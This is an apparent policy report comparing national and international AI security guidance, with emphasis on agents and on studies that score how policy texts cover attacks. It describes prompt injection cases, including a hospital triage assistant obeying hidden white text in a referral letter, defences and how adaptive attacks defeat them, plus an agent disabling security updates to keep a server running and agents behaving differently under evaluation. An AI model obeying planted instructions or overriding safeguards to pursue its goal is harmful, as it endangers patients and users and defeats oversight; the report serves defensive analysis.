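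IMDA's framework and the joint guidance differ more on how widely organisations should use agents. IMDA's framework helps companies match an agent's powers to the risks of a task. The joint guidance sets an upper limit on use and tells organisations to put resilience and reversibility before efficiency. Singapore's approach is easier to follow for a company that has already decided to use agents for something important, while a security officer can cite the joint guidance's limit as a clear reason to refuse such a use. I find the limit more convincing for now, given what the same agencies admit about testing.

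The other difference concerns accidents. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a server running as long as possible and might disable security updates because they require a restart. No attacker is involved, so under CSA's 2024 exclusions this would count as AI safety, and in Singapore it fits better in IMDA's framework. The distinction between accidents and attacks hardly matters for permissions, since an agent that cannot disable updates won't do so whether it misunderstood its goal or an attacker tricked it. It matters a good deal for testing, because ordinary tasks may reveal the accident, but testers have to try to trick the agent to find out whether an attacker could.

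### NIST's questions about agents

NIST has so far mostly collected views. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), dated 8 January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for ways to measure and improve the security of agents. The request also covered models that nobody has compromised but that pursue the wrong objective, so its scope, like that of the joint guidance, includes some accidents. In February the centre started a programme on standards for agents, which covers security, identity and the ability of different agents to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

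More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments, and their main message was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new regime, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). In NIST's report on the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters thought the fundamentals of cybersecurity still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

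The implementation guidance could come from NIST's control overlays, which are ready-made selections of controls from SP 800-53. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. As of 20 October 2026, it offered a draft outline only for predictive AI. The agent overlays could have more effect than any of the voluntary texts because federal agencies must follow SP 800-53.

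### Which measures have evidence behind them

The joint guidance reports no test results for its recommendations, and its scenarios are invented. It explains that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible" because existing evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. An agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated. The recommended measures still vary widely in how much support they have from other sources.

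Permissions enforced by ordinary software have the best support. An agent without credentials for the payment system can't make a payment, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. A tester can confirm this by logging in as the agent and attempting a payment. But a useful agent needs some permissions, and an attacker can misuse those.

Cryptographic identity is also mature technology, but it only establishes which agent sent a request. An agent that has just obeyed an instruction in a stranger's email still has valid keys and passes every identity check. Cryptographic identity therefore helps against impostors and in later investigations, but does little against prompt injection.

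Filters for malicious instructions have weaker support. The agencies say that input controls "can partially mitigate" common risks. This is fair, because researchers have often broken such defences and an attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one to get past the filter.

Human approval works only if the person has time to think. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take five hours. Most people would soon start approving actions without checking them. Limiting approval to a few irreversible actions, as both Singapore and the joint guidance do, makes careful checks more likely. The approver should also see the actual request, because the agent's summary may reflect an attacker's instructions.

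The recommendation with the least support is to have agents check one another. Suppose a hidden instruction works on a model 10% of the time. If three reviewing agents failed independently, all three would approve the malicious action once in 1,000 attempts (0.1³). But if all three run on the same model and read the same document, they may well fail together, and the rate could stay close to 10%. The joint guidance recommends using a second agent to validate tasks and requiring agreement among several agents, but it doesn't recommend using different models.

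*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper by CSA and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, similarly describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient. It also lists open problems that need more research.

### How long the guidance took

The length of the delay depends on when the threat began. Drafters could reasonably have known about it from February 2023, when Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, using text hidden in web pages to take over applications built on language models. Members of the public could run into the problem from roughly January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on its customer's behalf.

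| Text | Date | Months after the demonstration | Months after Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidelines on secure AI development | November 2023 | 9 | Earlier |
| CSA guidelines and companion guide | October 2024 | 20 | Earlier |
| CSA draft addendum on agents | October 2025 | 32 | 9 |
| IMDA framework for agents | January 2026 | 35 | 12 |
| Joint guidance on agents | May 2026 | 39 | 16 |
| CSA final addendum | June 2026 | 40 | 17 |
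| NIST overlays for agents | No draft by October 2026 | At least 44 | At least 21 |

Guidance specifically about agents arrived around three years after researchers showed the attack, but within a year and a half after a widely known product appeared. Waiting was partly justified because few organisations had agents to secure in 2023, and drafters would have had to guess how people would use them.

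Formal procedure accounts for only a small part of the longer delay. Most of the three years passed before anyone published a draft. CSA took eight months to finalize its draft, which owners could use in the meantime.

The figures also overstate the delay for the most useful measure, restricting the actions a model can trigger. This advice was already in the 2023 joint guidelines for developers. A company that followed it in 2023 would have had limits in place before it bought its first agent.

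## Studies that measured how AI policy texts cover security

Researchers who used a language model to score hundreds of AI policy texts found that the texts mention attacks on AI systems more often than almost any other risk. They also found that most texts that mention these attacks contain no specific measure against them. Other researchers have audited a few frameworks line by line or surveyed the guidance available to engineers. The results depend heavily on what each study counted as security and as coverage.

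### Scoring 1,000 texts with a language model

The largest study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, draws on AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents that Arnold, Schiff and colleagues presented in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown's CSET, published a pilot in October 2025 that classified more than 950 AGORA documents. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository published an update under the same title that extended the work to over 1,000 documents.

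To choose a language model for the job, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They picked Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to CSET. The model then scored every document on each of 24 risks:

- 1 means that the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 means minimal coverage, which is a few sentences at most and no specific measures.
- 3 means good coverage, which is explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more.

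One of the 24 risks, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", covers any weakness in an AI system, its development tools or its hardware that leads to unauthorised access, a data breach or manipulated behaviour.

In the pilot, this risk was among the three that the most documents covered, along with governance failure and lack of transparency. It is still among the top five in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current results. However, the researchers warn on the initiative's *AI Governance Map* that the model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for them to use that risk's ranking.

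The researchers warn that most of the documents are American, in English and from the federal government, so the ranking does not represent AI policy worldwide. They also warn that the model tended to find coverage where a document only contained governance-related language. A bill that sets up a committee on "secure and trustworthy AI" might therefore score higher than it should.

The test used to select the model also covered only six documents, so each reviewer gave only six scores for security, which is too few to show how often the model gets that risk right. In the spring of 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation and relied on spot checks. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that language models' assessments of AI policy vary with the prompt and the model. The ranking is probably more reliable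 than the individual scores, because a model that scored every risk too high would leave the order much the same.

### First for mentions, seventeenth for detail

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied only US federal texts in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, so the American bias was an advantage. They analyzed 684 documents whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, they counted how many documents mentioned it (a score of 2 or 3) and how many of those gave it good coverage (a score of 3). The table shows seven of the 24 risks.

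| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Risks from interacting agents | 9 | 1 | 11% |

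Nearly half of the documents (332) mention attacks on AI systems, more than mention any other risk. Of these, 259 give the topic a few sentences at most and offer no specific measures. Security ranks seventeenth by share of good coverage among the 23 risks that at least one document mentions.

That share somewhat understates how well the documents cover security, because passing mentions lower it. Toxic content has twice the share, but only 17 documents cover it well, compared with 73 for security. A legislator looking for a detailed rule to copy will find more of them on security than on any other risk except governance failure. But someone who opens a random document that mentions security will probably learn little about it.

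Hung and colleagues describe a common kind of thin coverage, in which a document directs an agency to draw up a roadmap for managing security vulnerabilities but gives no criteria for judging the roadmap. They think the brevity may be a deliberate choice to keep rules flexible or "symbolic governance" that acknowledges a risk without doing anything about it, but the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

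The study also asks whether the texts deal with the right parts of the economy. In a separate survey, 272 experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For every pair of risk and sector, the researchers calculated a gap:

gap = (v − 1)/4 − (documents that mention both the risk and the sector) / (documents that mention the risk)

Here v is the experts' rating, and the first term converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then took the root mean square of a sector's 24 gaps, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second version of the formula also accounts for how detailed the coverage is.

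Finance and insurance had the largest gap between vulnerability and mentions. The experts' median rating of its vulnerability was the maximum for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents in each of the seven risk groups mention it. More than half of the documents in every group mention public administration, although the experts thought it less vulnerable to most risks. When the researchers took detail into account, finance and health care had the two largest gaps.

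This is weak evidence that banks' AI systems lack protection. AGORA mostly leaves out laws that apply to all technology, and finance and health care have many general rules, some of which may cover AI. The formula is also strict, because a sector with the maximum rating would show no gap only if every document on the risk mentioned that sector. Hung and colleagues therefore advise readers to use the scores only to rank sectors.

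The count is also limited because it includes bills that Congress never passed and gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

### Outside the United States

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers some of what the American data leave out. The researchers examined jurisdictions with no developer of frontier models, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya. They recorded individual provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI, rather than scoring whole documents, and noted where a search had found nothing.

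This study also found that provisions on assessing serious risks name cyber risk relatively often. Twenty-one of them do, as many as name fundamental rights and almost twice as many as name loss of control over AI. Only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six are binding and 90 provide for self-assessment. Most of the 136 name a type of test without stating what result would count as a failure. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework, is one of very few government toolkits in the sample that name specific technical attacks.

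The study seems to be the closest anyone has come to directly comparing the security content of national AI rules, but security was not its main subject. Its "cyber" category does not clearly separate attacks on AI from attacks that use AI. The study also leaves out defence and most rules that are not specific to general-purpose models. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge partly explains why the EU appears the most complete.

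A comparison by West, Hubbard and Friedman of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US organisation, is closer in subject but has no scores. They sorted the contents of several frameworks under the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They found that detailed frameworks, such as AI Verify and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, complement broad statements such as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at a 2023 summit on AI safety. Because NIST's framework supplied the categories and was also one of the texts compared, the method is good at showing how closely the other texts resemble it but could easily miss a weakness that they all share with it.

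### Three frameworks, line by line

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a much closer reading of three texts, which five researchers audited between May 2023 and May 2024: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit of Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment checklist for trustworthy AI. The researchers acknowledge that the last two were never meant as security standards, but included them because many organisations treat them as security guidance.

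The auditors looked for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. For example, the ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how data flows through their systems but does not require it. The auditors found 136 concerns and assigned each one a root cause: a data vulnerability, an unenforceable control, an under-defined process or an ambiguous specification. They also estimated each concern's probability P, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), and severity S, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and multiplied the two to get a risk score.

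The audit's four metrics all depend on these judgements. N is the number of concerns in a framework, and N꜀ is the number with root cause c.

- Risk Severity Index (RSI) = sum of all risk scores / N
- Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) for cause c = sum of the risk scores with cause c / sum of all risk scores
- Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) = sum, over all causes, of (N꜀ / N) × RCVS for that cause
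- Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) = 100 × (concerns with high or extremely high risk) / N

| | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| RSI (maximum 20) | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Average RCVS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| AVPI | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| CSGP | 69% | 80% | 75% |

Two of these metrics provide very little information about security. The RCVS values of a framework are shares of a total, so they add up to 1. Their average is therefore 0.25 with four root causes and 0.33 with three, whatever the framework contains. ALTAI has the higher average only because its concerns have three root causes instead of four.

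The AVPI mainly measures how much a framework's concerns cluster under one root cause. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes, and the paper interprets this score as the greatest exposure to attack. A framework with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, while one with 1,000 concerns of equal severity, spread evenly over the four causes, would score 0.25.

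The CSGP is more meaningful, but the paper misdescribes it. The ICO toolkit's figure of 80% means that the auditors rated 80% of its concerns as high-risk, but the paper's summary presents it as the share of high-risk concerns that remain unresolved. The paper also reports NIST's result inconsistently, as 69% in the main results and 56% in the discussion, while its own count of risk levels (49 of 78 concerns rated high or extremely high) gives 63%. One table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

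Even without these errors, the numbers would depend on the auditors' judgement of how likely a vague sentence is to cause a data breach, not on records of actual breaches. The auditors agreed closely with one another, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their estimates could still be wrong. Four industry experts checked only some of the concerns, mostly those with the highest ratings, and the researchers dropped 12 as a result. Some of the remaining concerns have little to do with attackers. One is that the ICO toolkit calls for information to be "easy to understand" without defining the phrase.

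The audit's list of drafting faults is more useful than its ranking. Under-defined processes were the most common fault in both NIST's framework and ALTAI. In NIST's framework, the auditors pointed to terms such as "acceptable limits", which two organisations could interpret in completely different ways. The framework's main item on security fits this criticism, because it requires an evaluation but sets no standard for the result. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) similarly finds that NIST's framework and the machine learning principles of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lack a rule for turning evidence into a reproducible verdict. However, the paper proposes its own rule and includes it in the comparison.

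### Which stages of a system's life get attention

Before writing its code of practice, the British government commissioned a review from Queen's University Belfast, *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues searched about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards bodies, 31 industry reports and 20 government documents. Most of the research and guidance concerned the design of secure AI, and far less dealt with development, deployment or monitoring.

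The MIT mapping shows the opposite pattern. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* page, policy documents mention risks most often for deployment and operation, and less often for data collection. The results probably differ because the samples contain different kinds of documents. More than three quarters of the Belfast sample is academic, and academics mostly study how to attack a model or build one that resists attack, while legislators are more concerned with products that people already use. An engineer who wants to prevent data poisoning may get little help from either kind of document, because research papers rarely contain practical guidance and policy texts less often mention risks during data collection, when much of the poisoning happens.

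The Belfast team also examined the evidence behind the advice. About 60% of the academic papers presented attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model, and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. The team found no evaluations of defences in real-world use. Guidance from governments and standards bodies relied on expert analysis and literature reviews instead of experiments. A text that covers an attack in detail can therefore recommend a defence that hasn't been shown to work outside a laboratory.

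The review clearly defines its subject as harm caused by a deliberate attacker. But it covers only publications in English and, for research, only leading journals and conferences. Its coverage ends in 2023, before the ETSI standard and the first guidance on agents. Only 61 of its documents come from governments or standards bodies, so it is more informative about research than about policy.

### How a text can cover security and miss the attacks

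The mapping puts all attacks on AI systems into one category, so a text's security score doesn't show whether it addresses AI-specific attacks. For example, a bill with two detailed paragraphs requiring an agency to restrict access to its AI systems, install updates within 30 days and report intrusions would deserve a 3 for security, even though it contained nothing specific against data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection.

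*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3, based on one author's judgement. They average 0.73 on "Security & Conflict", with the EU's AI Act at 0.5 and Anthropic's safety policy at 2.3. Because this category covers conflict as well as security, the Act's low score doesn't show that it neglects AI-specific attacks, several of which are named in Article 15.

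Many documents can therefore count as covering security even if few of them address a particular attack. The published scores do not show how many of the 73 US federal documents with good coverage of security contain a measure against data poisoning or prompt injection.

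## Which requirements recur and which threats are missed

Sixteen of the main texts on AI security mention, on average, about three of seven common attacks, and they rarely include a specific requirement against the ones they mention. Their requirements overlap much more on general good practice, such as testing and keeping records, most of which comes from conventional cybersecurity.

### Seven attacks in sixteen texts

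In the table below, "named" means the text names the attack or describes what the attacker does. "Specific" means it also requires or recommends an identifiable action against that attack. Voluntary recommendations count, except in texts that distinguish "shall" from "should", where only a "shall" counts. A dash means the text neither names nor describes the attack. A question mark means another reader could reasonably mark the cell differently.

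A jailbreak alone doesn't count as prompt injection. The confidentiality column covers only attacks that work through a model's outputs, because copying weights has its own column.

| Text | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Evasion | Prompt injection | Confidentiality attacks | Theft of weights | Cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts, Paris Call (four texts) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
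| G7 code of conduct | – | – | – | – | –? | Specific | – |
| Joint guidelines of 2023 | Specific | Specific | Named | Named | Specific | Specific? | – |
| EN 304 223 | Specific | –? | Named | Named | Named | Named? | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Specific? | Specific? | Specific? | –? | Specific? | –? | – |
| Draft standard prEN 18282 | Specific? | Specific? | Specific? | Specific? | Specific? | Named | –? |
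| EU code of practice, security measures | Specific | – | – | – | – | Specific | – |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (two texts) | – | Named? | – | – | – | Specific? | – |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Specific | Named? | Named | Named? | Named | Named? | –? |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Named? | Named? | Named? | Named? | Named? | Named? | Named? |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | –? | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific? | –? | – |
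| Singapore's guidelines and companion guide | Named? | –? | Named? | Named? | Named? | –? | –? |
| **Texts that name it, with doubtful cells** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| **Texts with a clearly specific requirement** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only 11 of the 112 combinations of text and attack have a clearly specific requirement. Counting doubtful cases would raise the total to 24.

Most of the doubt is about whether a duty counts as a specific requirement when it leaves the choice of measure open. Article 15 requires providers to have measures against four of the attacks but doesn't say which measures. A lawyer would probably call that specific, but an engineer might not. The two American state laws raise the same question about model weights.

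Other doubts each concern a single text. CEN-CENELEC could still change the draft standard, and its clause on prompt injection is very short. TC260 lists countermeasures for its risks, but some are too general to count. Singapore's companion guide draws on longer lists of threats, so its row may understate its coverage. EN 304 223 requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights but does not mention theft.

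### The requirements that recur

Seven requirements recur. The joint guidelines and EN 304 223 contain all of them, and the security measures in the EU code of practice lack only a check on suppliers. The next table shows how many of three laws make each requirement binding on companies: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The count covers the whole AI Act because other articles require risk management, technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems.

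| Requirement | Laws that make it binding | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3 | The state laws cover only catastrophic risks |
| Incident response | 3 | The state laws cover only critical safety incidents |
| Documentation | 3 | The state laws require a published framework, not technical records |
| Testing | 1, arguably 3 | The state laws concern a model's dangers more than its security |
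| Logging and monitoring | 1 | Only for high-risk systems |
| Supply-chain checks | 1 | Only against tampered components, "where appropriate" |
| Access control | 0 by name | Duties to protect systems or weights imply it |

According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework that SB 53 requires must describe how developers use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their countermeasures. There is doubt about testing because these assessments could include an attempt to steal the model weights but do not have to.

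Organisations that adopt a standard or work for a government are in a different position. EN 304 223 makes all seven compulsory for anyone who claims to follow it. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls, which cover the same topics. China's filing procedure makes much of GB/T 45654-2025 hard to avoid.

Engineers knew all seven requirements long before language models existed. ETSI's provision on incident plans would work equally well for a payroll system, but its provision on recording the origin of public training data would not, because payroll software isn't trained on public data. Even familiar requirements can be weak. EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to evaluate their access control and "identify appropriate measures", but that provision doesn't require them to apply those measures.

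### The threats with uneven coverage

**Indirect prompt injection.** Seven of the texts mention prompt injection in some form, but only GB/T 45654-2025 clearly requires a countermeasure, continuous monitoring of inputs. Few texts distinguish indirect from direct injection. The distinction matters because a company can close the account of a user who types malicious instructions, but someone who plants them in a document may never have had an account. The guidance written for AI agents covers indirect injection much better.

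Nine texts name theft of model weights, more than name any other attack, and the EU code has the most detailed measures against it. But the code covers only the most capable models. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on patient records also has weights worth stealing, since they may reveal something about the patients. EN 304 223 would leave the hospital to decide what protection is proportionate.

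Not all of the documents clearly cover insider threats. Both state laws refer to "internal or external parties", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* includes the phrase in its summary. The G7 code calls for a programme to detect insider threats. EN 304 223 does not mention insiders, and Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may exclude them.

The EU code goes furthest. Its security annex, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, in addition to background checks and training. The background checks may not cover a contractor who labels training data and could poison the model, so the developer would have to rely on its check for tampered data.

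The texts that name confidentiality attacks mostly cover attacks on training data or the copying of a whole model. An attacker can also take part of a model without access to the stored file. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models sold as online services, describes how researchers recovered one layer of some OpenAI models through the ordinary interface for less than $20. Providers then restricted the interface features that made this possible. Copying a whole model through its answers seems harder. One study found that imitations learned the original's style but little of its knowledge, so the EU code's omission of model extraction may matter less than it appears to.

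Customers' prompts get less attention in the texts. To reduce computation, a service may store its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. An attacker can then test a guess at how someone else's prompt begins by checking whether the answer comes back faster. A 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers found such storage at eight, seven of which shared it between customers. CEN-CENELEC's definition of a confidentiality attack lists training data, model parameters and hidden instructions as examples, but not other customers' prompts.

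**Cost and availability.** TC260's framework is the only text in the table that names attacks meant to waste computing power, though the 2026 guidance on agents also covers them. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that hides decoy puzzles in a document. The model works through the puzzles and still gives the right answer, but in one test it took up to 46 times as long. At that rate, a reply that normally takes five seconds would take nearly four minutes, which is too long for an emergency department, though a shop could tolerate it.

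Risks can pass from a model's developer to its customers and users. Article 15 puts its duties on the provider of the finished system, who may know little about the model inside it. The EU code puts its duties on the model's developer, who reports to the AI Office. The code also tells developers to make it easier for customers and users to report serious incidents to them or to the authorities. But unlike EN 304 223, its security measures don't require developers to warn customers and users.

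### A hidden instruction in a hospital

Suppose a company sells an assistant that ranks emergency patients by urgency, built on a language model it buys from a large Californian developer. A hospital in the EU runs the assistant, which reads referral letters and nurses' notes. One patient brings a letter containing white text on a white background that tells the assistant to give the bearer top priority. The assistant follows this instruction, so that patient is seen first and someone with chest pain waits longer.

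The AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The table is based on the assumptions that the delayed high-risk rules already apply, that the supplier and the hospital both follow EN 304 223, that the developer has signed the EU code, and that both the code and SB 53 cover the developer's model.

| Text | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | The assistant's supplier | Take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, where appropriate |
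| EN 304 223 | The supplier | Vet the model's developer, repeat evaluations of the model, limit the assistant's permissions and warn the hospital of threats it can't resolve |
| EN 304 223 | The hospital | Test the assistant before use, log what it does, adapt its recovery plan to attacks on AI and pass warnings on to staff |
| EU code of practice | The model's developer | Protect the weights and make safeguards against systemic risks withstand jailbreaks |
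| SB 53 | The model's developer | Publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risks |

Of the four, only Article 15 would legally require a defence against this attack, and only if its list covers prompt injection. Even then, the supplier would have to work out what to do. The EU code and SB 53 impose substantial duties on the developer, but none of those duties concerns a misleading referral letter.

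EN 304 223 gives the most practical help. A hospital that received a proper warning could tell nurses to read the letter themselves before accepting an unusual ranking. Limiting the assistant's permissions would help as little here as with the CV-scoring tool, because ranking patients is the assistant's job. The standard only recommends that designers allow for human oversight, but it requires technical measures to support a nurse's check if the hospital counts that check as a safeguard.

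The supplier's obvious first step would be to clean the letters, and *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) offers some evidence on how well that works. It tried ten hidden instructions, three times each, on a chatbot that read customers' emails, and about 75% of the attempts succeeded. Stripping formatting codes from the emails and marking where each one began and ended cut the rate to about 10%. The test covered one small model in a laboratory, and the percentages can't be exact, since 75% of 30 attempts is 22.5.

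The test also used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and adjust. In work that Zhou and colleagues review, one team adapted its attacks to eight defences against indirect prompt injection and succeeded in more than half of its attempts against each. Another team beat all twelve defences it tried, including some against jailbreaks.

Stronger designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. These designs suit an email assistant, which can summarise a stranger's message without letting it determine an action. They are less suitable for triage, because a genuine letter about a heart condition should change the ranking. The supplier could instead have the assistant rank each patient with and without the letter, and refer any case with a large difference to a nurse. This would take little effort and would catch this attack, along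 with some honest letters that a nurse should probably read anyway.

None of the four texts requires such a comparison or sets an attack success rate above which the hospital must not use the assistant. None clearly requires the model's developer to tell the supplier how often the model obeys hidden instructions. ETSI requires developers to warn system operators, and a supplier that adapts a model for a hospital is itself a developer. The supplier must therefore warn the hospital, but the model's developer, which knows the most, does not necessarily have to warn the supplier.

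The four texts also don't require anyone to tell the patient who waited, though medical law may. EN 304 223 only recommends supporting "affected entities" after an incident, and its odd definition of that group may not include the patient.

### A check against six security guarantees

The columns in the first table come from lists of attacks, so they could share a blind spot with those lists. Zhou and colleagues started instead from what the parties to an online model service need from one another. They derived six guarantees:

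- The model and the applications built on it stay secret.
- Users' data and training data stay private.
- The model follows the rules that its provider and the application's developer have set.
- Customers get the model they paid for, and the bill is correct.
- The service stays available at a bounded cost.
- People can trace where outputs came from and audit the system's behaviour.

They then rated seven groups of texts against the guarantees, including the AI Act, NIST's framework with its generative AI profile, and the Chinese rules. Their results support the finding on cost. Engineers' lists from OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, all include attacks that waste resources, but NIST's profile doesn't list resource abuse as a risk. None of the 50 defences in the review was designed to prevent resource abuse, so a drafter who wanted to require such a defence could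 cite little beyond ordinary limits on use.

Zhou and colleagues judge coverage of prompt injection less harshly. They count a guarantee as covered if a text lists concrete threats or requirements for it, so naming an attack can be enough. They credit the AI Act with partial coverage of the first three guarantees, because Articles 15 and 55 apply only to high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. Two of them checked their agreement on a sample of the studies, but they report no such check for the ratings of laws and standards.

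The fourth guarantee exposes a threat with no column in the table. Zhou and colleagues call it service integrity and define it with two conditions, which must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

M\* is the model in the contract and S is what the service actually runs. D measures the difference between the probability distributions of their answers, and ε allows for harmless differences between computers. In the second condition, τ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) the service actually processes, π is the published price for that number, and c is the bill. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and one that overstates the token count breaks the second.

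Tests in 2024 found possible signs of such substitution. Researchers tested 31 services that claimed to run one of four openly available models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the published weights. Some providers may have compressed the model to save money, or configured it badly. Zhou and colleagues found no framework that requires customers to be able to verify which model handled a request.

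Replacing a model after it has been tested undermines the security testing that the texts repeatedly require, even if a drafter could reasonably treat the replacement as a matter for contract law. A security test is only informative if the service keeps running the model that was tested. The supplier of the triage assistant might test one model in March and receive answers from a weaker copy in June, particularly if it buys access through a reseller. EN 304 223 requires the supplier to repeat evaluations of a model it intends to use, but not to keep checking that it still gets the same one.

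Customers can already partly check which model a service is running. One statistical test compares the service's answers with answers from the published weights, using about ten samples per prompt on average, and it typically detected altered models about 77% of the time. For a closed model, whose weights aren't published, a customer could only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which would reveal a change but not whether the original model was the right one. Neither comparison can show whether the customer was billed correctly. A law that guaranteed more would have to require proof from the provider, and the methods for producing such proof are still slow or need the provider's hardware.

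## Why coverage varies, and whether it matters

Some texts on AI security name most of the common attacks and others name none. The clearest differences are explained by what a text is meant to protect and when it was drafted, though no single cause explains all of the variation. Legal form affects how much detail a text gives, but not which attacks it names. The variation causes problems, mainly because buyers can't compare one supplier's security claims with another's. But there are good reasons not to make every country require the same defences.

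### Six explanations and how to test them

A good test of why coverage varies compares two texts that differ in one main respect. The closest match is between two texts from Singapore's government, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and CSA's addendum on agents. Both are voluntary and cover the same technology, but IMDA oversees the digital economy, whereas CSA deals with cyberattacks.

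| Possible explanation | Texts compared | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's job | IMDA's framework and CSA's addendum | Little |
| Legal form | Article 15 of the AI Act and the draft standard prEN 18282 | Authors and date |
| The thing protected | Article 15 and the security measures in the EU code of practice | Legal force and date |
| Date | Article 15 as proposed in 2021 and as adopted in 2024 | Parliament and Council had amended it |
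| The meaning of "security" | CSA's addendum and the five-country guidance on agents | Countries and level of caution |
| Lack of proven defences | NIST's control SI-7 and its Measure 2.7 | Purpose of the documents |

IMDA wants organisations to adopt agents "with greater confidence". Its framework lists prompt injection alongside hallucination and bias as a problem that agents inherit from language models. CSA's addendum starts from the attacker's perspective and has owners trace untrusted data through the agent's workflow. Both documents still recommend limiting access and requiring human approval for serious actions, so an issuer's role seems to affect what it emphasises more than which measures it recommends. The G7's code of conduct and the joint guidelines of 2023 differ far more, but the code is also shorter and covers only the most advanced models.

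Article 15 deals with attacks in three sentences, while the draft standard that supports it has room for definitions, a procedure, tests and both kinds of prompt injection. But a statute can list attacks in one sentence, so brevity can't explain leaving them out. Article 15 lists five dangers, while California's SB 53 mentions only the protection of model weights.

That difference fits what each law protects. Article 15 concerns a product whose behaviour an attacker might change, and SB 53 concerns models that could cause a catastrophe if the wrong people obtained them. EU law contains the same split, since the code of practice has detailed measures against stealing a frontier model but none against evasion. China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets numerical limits on forbidden content but no pass rate for finding backdoors, which suits a standard concerned largely with public order.

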